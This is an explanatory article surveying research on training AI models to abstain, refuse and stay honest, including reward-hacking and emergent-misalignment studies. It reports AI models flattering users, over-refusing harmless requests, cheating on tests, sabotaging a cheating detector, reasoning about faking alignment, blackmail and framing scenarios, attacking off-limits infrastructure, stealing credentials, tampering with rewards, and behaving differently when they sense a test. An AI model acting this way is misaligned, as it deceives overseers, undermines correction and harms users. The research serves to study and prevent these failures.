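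On Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, a smaller model stayed useful with penalties of up to 10. It abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles but only 5–15% of easy ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, though, the model nearly failed, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 before recovering to about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering and never resumed.

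### How a model falls silent

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty can make a model stop answering even questions it usually gets right. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. If a correct answer scores 1 and a mistake scores −4, answering an easy question scores 0.75 on average and answering a hard one scores −3.5. The best policy answers only the easy questions. But the parameters that control whether the model answers are partly shared between questions, and training on the hard questions lowers the probability of answering much more strongly than training on the easy ones raises it.

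Once the model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If it answers with probability $a$, the reward gradient for the decision to answer contains the factor $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The gradient of the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, contains the same factor and shrinks with it. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model answers less, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

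Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions, making the first token a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced an answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

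GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of a rare penalty. One wrong answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5 whatever penalty the designers chose.

Wei and colleagues had already set the penalty at 1, so this distortion couldn't affect their threshold. Che and colleagues give this as one reason TruthRL worked. Another is that collapse happens only if answering every training question would lose points overall, and with retrieved documents the untrained Llama model was right slightly more often than it was wrong. But meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B started with 48.1% wrong and 30.6% right on CRAG, and after TruthRL training it still answered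 a third of the questions, about three quarters of them correctly. Che and colleagues also chose their training mixture to meet the condition, and they haven't tested models that can decline in their own words at any point in a reply.

Practice can keep a model answering even if its accuracy starts slightly below the threshold at which answering is worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths, where it started at 70% accuracy. By Chow's rule, a model with that accuracy should stop answering if the penalty for a mistake is more than about 2.3. The model stopped in both runs with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3.

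One run is weak evidence, but Bottman and Oblomkov have better evidence from other tasks. The model chose between a claim that received a fixed reward without being checked and an attempt that received a larger reward if a checker accepted it. In the control runs, a lottery rewarded attempts at random at the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below the threshold, the model kept making attempts in five runs with the real checker and in none with the lottery. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because attempts become more accurate with practice while the penalty makes them rarer. The near-failure and recovery on the logic puzzles look like the same race.

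Their remedy is to give a large reward for attempts at first and reduce it once the model has improved. On their harder logic problems, this kept the share of honest verdicts at 78–82% at the end of training, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the lower reward from the start. They did not try the equivalent for abstention, which would be to start with a small penalty and raise it.

### Reporting confidence instead

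Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. The training reward combines a bonus for a right answer with a Brier score, $1 - (y - q)^2$, where $q$ is the reported confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

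The bonus for correct answers matters because, with the Brier score alone, a model would gain by getting hard questions reliably wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. A bonus of 2 for each right answer raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1.

On the mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this method raised the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence figure came from a small classifier attached to the network, so the result may not hold for models that state their confidence in words. Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated confidence on MATH and found that training models directly to abstain scored better whenever mistakes were penalized. The two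 results probably differ because stated confidence is harder to get right, and because their abstaining models hadn't stopped answering altogether.

### From bad answers to evasive ones

Refusing a harmful request is much like declining a hard question. If helping with a harmless request scores 1, refusing scores 0 and helping with a harmful request scores −9, then helping has a higher expected score than refusing only when the request is more than 90% likely to be harmless. A model following this rule would refuse a chemistry student's question that looked 15% likely to be malicious. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*.

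In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The assistant had learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. Those people had tended to choose the evasive reply when a prompt was harmful, so training rewarded evasion as well as penalising harm.

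Constitutional AI was an attempt to train a harmless assistant that still engaged with the question. In the first stage, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers according to a written principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant usually explained its objections instead of evading the question. Too much of this training made the model lecture people or add stock phrases of reassurance.

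More recent safety training can still cause over-refusal. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning made a Llama model less helpful on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while training it to recover from flawed reasoning avoided this. Training intended to increase refusals can also reduce them, as happened with DPO on pairs of refusals.

### The most helpful safe answer

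*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing. In the paper's example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a firework-type charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had trained on refusals, supplied the details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when slightly different wording made the purpose sound worse. Its training had taught it to judge the question's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

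*Safe-completion* training judges the answer. One grader scores its safety from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations, and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two. Suppose the graders gave these scores to four replies to the firework question:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
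| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General overview without the dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal no longer reliably scores well. Training that compares each attempt with the average would penalise it almost as strongly as with the full instructions. The model also has good answers to copy, because earlier supervised fine-tuning demonstrates direct answers, partial answers and refusals that suggest alternatives.

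OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment with otherwise identical models. It also compared them in its products, where GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe completions | Judged more helpful, refusal training | Judged more helpful, safe completions |
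|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures exclude ties. Safe completions also made the remaining failures less severe. They reduced the share of replies that people rated clearly unsafe by a third in the controlled experiment and by half in the products.

An automatic grader gave similar results overall on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on plainly harmless or malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit acts. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but this overstates the method's benefit. By definition, the scale gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal and a higher mark to a refusal that offers safety advice, which is the behaviour the training rewarded.

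The gain on harmless requests, which is a better guide to over-refusal, was small. OpenAI also tested 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, including harmless ones that sounded risky. The controlled model was as safe as its refusal-trained counterpart and about half a point more helpful. That gain is an average over harmful and harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how much came from fewer needless refusals.

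By 2026, researchers were trying to improve refusals as well as reduce them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safety training that adds explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what the model says when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Cheng's case for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that prohibitions are a sounder basis for alignment than preferences. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and on many interacting qualities, such as detail and tone. A choice between two answers records very little of this, but it does pick up superficial features, including agreement with the user. Cheng argues that this is why preference-trained models tend to flatter people.

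Cheng argues that errors are easier to pin down because a false statement or a set of instructions for making malware is wrong in any context, and a grader can check for each fault separately. Each new prohibition removes some possible answers and restores none. With enough prohibitions, Cheng claims, the remaining answers will be roughly acceptable. The argument draws on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

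Cheng presents no new experiments, and relies on existing results such as Zhu and colleagues' failure-only training and Constitutional AI.

The experiments on abstention count against the claim about what remains after prohibitions. Answering "I don't know" or refusing every request produces no false statements and no malware, so prohibitions of that kind allow both. Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining across the board, even though right answers still earned a reward. Penalties alone would give even less reason to answer. A trainer could also prohibit unhelpful answers, but judging whether an answer is unhelpful requires the context that prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

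Failure-only training avoided this problem because its checker scored any response without the right answer −1, so "I don't know" would have been penalised along with every wrong number. A rule that penalises everything except the right answer fully specifies that answer, so trainers can write one only where a program can already identify it.

Constitutional AI is a weak example for a different reason. Neither of its training stages used only negative feedback. The first raised the probability of improved answers and penalised nothing, and the second used comparisons between answers, the kind of signal that Cheng criticises. Cheng calls its principles mainly negative, and many of them do describe harms to avoid. The method shows that written principles can guide training, but it provides little evidence about whether negative feedback would be enough. Cheng also credits it with making Claude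 less prone to flattery than other companies' models, but those models differ from Claude in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

Safety rules are also less clear-cut than Cheng's argument requires. Whether a reply about fireworks is dangerous depends on how much practical detail it gives. Under OpenAI's newer policy, the test is whether a reply would meaningfully help someone do harm, so the company's safety grader gives partial scores. Cheng's argument is stronger for plain factual errors, which a grader can often check without knowing anything about the user.

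Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and suggests using prohibitions for safety and accuracy and preferences for the rest. Cheng argues that this separation would stop the preference for agreeable answers from compromising safety. OpenAI's controlled experiment gives some support to combining the two, at least for dangerous requests. It multiplied the safety and usefulness scores, so an answer had to be both safe and useful to get a high reward. People preferred the resulting model to one trained mainly on when to refuse.

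## Reports from AI companies' own training runs

A company training a commercial model combines many feedback signals, and a fault in the combination may go unnoticed until people use the product. Some companies have published accounts of such faults, and others have deliberately reproduced a fault using parts of their real training process.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including fresher data and changes to memory. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to ChatGPT's replies.

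OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

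$$\text{frank} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The frank reply wins while $w$ is below one third, and the flattering reply wins above it. If GRPO compared only these two replies, the frank one's advantage would jump from +1 to −1 at that point, because dividing by the standard deviation hides how close the totals are. (OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm or give its weights.)

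OpenAI's testing did not catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings should do well in them whether or not it has improved. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as wrong.

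In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account is more cautious about the cause, offering an early assessment that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Measuring how much user ratings contributed would require training the same update again without them. Even that wouldn't show whether the model learned to flatter because people rewarded agreement or because they penalised disagreement.

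### Cheating that spread

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an experiment. It tested whether cheating during ordinary reinforcement learning could cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect earlier in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code.

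Researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through its instructions or by training it on documents that described them. One trick ends the program before any test runs, so that no test can fail. The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that were vulnerable to these tricks, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

The model also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When it worked on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with malicious users.

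Rewarding a model for cheating can also change its other behaviour, because both depend on shared parameters. Pretraining text presumably links cheating with other kinds of misconduct, so a model that becomes more inclined to cheat may become more inclined to misbehave in those ways too.

### Three remedies

MacDiarmid and colleagues first tried to prevent the cheating, including by penalising it. When the model didn't learn to cheat, the wider misbehaviour didn't develop. But penalising cheating requires a reliable way to detect it, and penalising visible signs of misconduct can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

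The researchers also tried ordinary safety training, using human preferences on chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. More varied safety training was effective. Limited training coverage also explains why some models refuse harmful requests but continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

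The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the instructions during training to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and was rewarded for it as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Training under the original instructions had also reinforced disobedience, because each successful cheat broke those instructions, whereas the new instructions permitted cheating.

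People who train dogs or other learners also use rewards whose meaning depends on the situation. Here the instruction determines what the reward means, and a policy-gradient update can respond to the instruction because it is part of the prompt. Inoculation doesn't make the model more honest on programming tasks, so it works best as protection against cheating that other measures fail to prevent.

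### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers have tested these findings on public models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so honest solutions would fail. They measured misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two scenarios designed to tempt the model. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor its thoughts. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence.

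Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more, while models trained on a repaired version of the same problems did not. This control shows that the extra training on code alone did not cause the increase. With inoculation prompting, models scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before the reinforcement learning began, mainly on the blackmail test, but scores were still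 higher with the documents when the researchers left that test out.

Documents could create a new link more easily than break an old one. When another set of documents described models that cheat as favouring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, the model gave more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. A model's outputs about a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how rewarding that behaviour will change the model.

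The UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four public models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, even though they were also told not to use them. Misbehaviour beyond cheating varied greatly between models. One framed a colleague in 71% of trials, the highest rate of the four, while the largest model's behaviour changed little or even improved.

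They found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with instructions that allowed cheating. However, the experiment was a weak test of inoculation because they trained the 7-billion-parameter model only once with each instruction and there was little misbehaviour to remove. A KL penalty may have limited its spread in every run. Jose and Stastny's repeated runs are better evidence that inoculation can work, although they cover only one model.

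### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model can also pass the usual tests because those tests don't resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

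| Share of insecure code in training | Bad answers, GPT-4o | Bad answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, diluting the bad examples removed nearly all the visible misbehaviour, but most of the misbehaviour triggered by the cue remained. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code had a similar result. The models passed the standard test but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. This supports the finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that chat-based safety training works only in some contexts.

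Inoculation had the same weakness. The instruction used in training became a cue for misbehaviour, and so did harmless instructions with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic applies inoculation during reinforcement learning, which is probably on-policy. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own outputs, the cues had less effect, though some misbehaviour remained.

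### A larger run in 2026

Anthropic researchers have since studied what might happen if a company did little to prevent cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

In one simulation, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that every target outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked outside infrastructure anyway, after describing it as real. In other simulations, it stole credentials to reach an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

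Hacker-Opus misbehaved when doing so could earn a high score. When a test had no obvious grader, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. The 2025 model had attempted sabotage, so cheating doesn't always lead to the same other misbehaviour. A developer relying on ordinary alignment tests could easily have missed the problem in Hacker-Opus.

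Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training may have contributed to recent security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked servers belonging to the company Hugging Face. In their simulations, a model trained this way carried out such attacks, but that does not show that the same kind of training caused the real ones. Comparing the model with its starting version also does not show how much of the change came from cheating and how much from a large amount of reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny address that question on a much smaller scale with their repaired problems.

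Other developers try to remove opportunities to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes cheating by the Chinese company Xiaomi's model during training on software repairs. The model sometimes installed a newer version of the software and read the fix there instead of working it out from the bug report. Xiaomi restricted access to such material and added training data about alignment. It then had a separate "hack agent" search the tasks for remaining weaknesses, and repeated the process until the agent found none. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't depend on catching each cheat after it happens, but it can miss weaknesses that the hack agent isn't skilled enough to find. Xiaomi therefore also audited the training itself.

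### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Companies also try to give a model a stable character before most of its reinforcement learning, often by training it on a written constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well such a character holds up when later rewards oppose it. They used OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-20b and a constitution they wrote themselves, so this was a controlled study rather than a report on a commercial training run.

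The constitution required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to measure how much of the training survived. The model learned the rules from synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising answers to the same requests in plain language. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of new rewritten requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original by 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65% at 120 steps. A model whose constitution lacked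 the rule against harm was about as slow to change, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

The character-trained models seemed to remember their rules but rationalize breaking them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

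A second experiment used programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in questions about following the constitution didn't help, although some of them were about gaming a metric. The models were rewarded for their answers in single-turn conversations, and what they learned there didn't carry over to longer programming tasks. Automatic monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one of the two sets of programming tasks.

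More of the character survived in behaviour that the new rewards didn't target. After the same training, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious grading loophole. Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more on a test of honesty but barely affected the character-trained models. The cheese preference mostly survived, while the preference for America often faded, even when the new rewards didn't oppose it. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

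These results may explain why character training survived later reinforcement learning in earlier studies, where the rewards didn't directly favour the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues made the conflict unusually strong, since half of the prompts in the first experiment contained the mathematical disguise and every programming task in the second was open to cheating. They also tested only one fairly small model, so their figures are a poor guide to how quickly a commercial model would change.

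### Models that consider their own training

In most of these experiments, training changes a model whether or not the model understands the process. Jose and Stastny point out that increasingly capable models may resist modification, for example by guarding their goals or deliberately underperforming. A model would have to look beyond its current task to protect its goals in this way. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sought reward beyond its current task.

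Resistance of this kind would be hard to detect from the rewards, because a grader that sees only the answer gives the same score whether the model answered sincerely or strategically. If models often answered strategically, good scores in training would be weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Comparing one release with the next

Comparing a new model with its predecessor doesn't show which part of training caused a difference, because the two can differ in their data, their rewards and many other respects. OpenAI's update that made its model more flattering, for example, combined at least three changes. To isolate the effect of one training signal, a company would have to train a second model in the same way except for that signal. This is very expensive at such a scale, and companies rarely do it.

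Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, barely estimates whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

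Golechha and colleagues tried a simple version of that measurement on a model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was being tested reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. In a model that hadn't learned to cheat, the same kind of message slightly increased misbehaviour. The differences were small and the researchers tested only these two models, so the results can't be used to correct a company's published scores.
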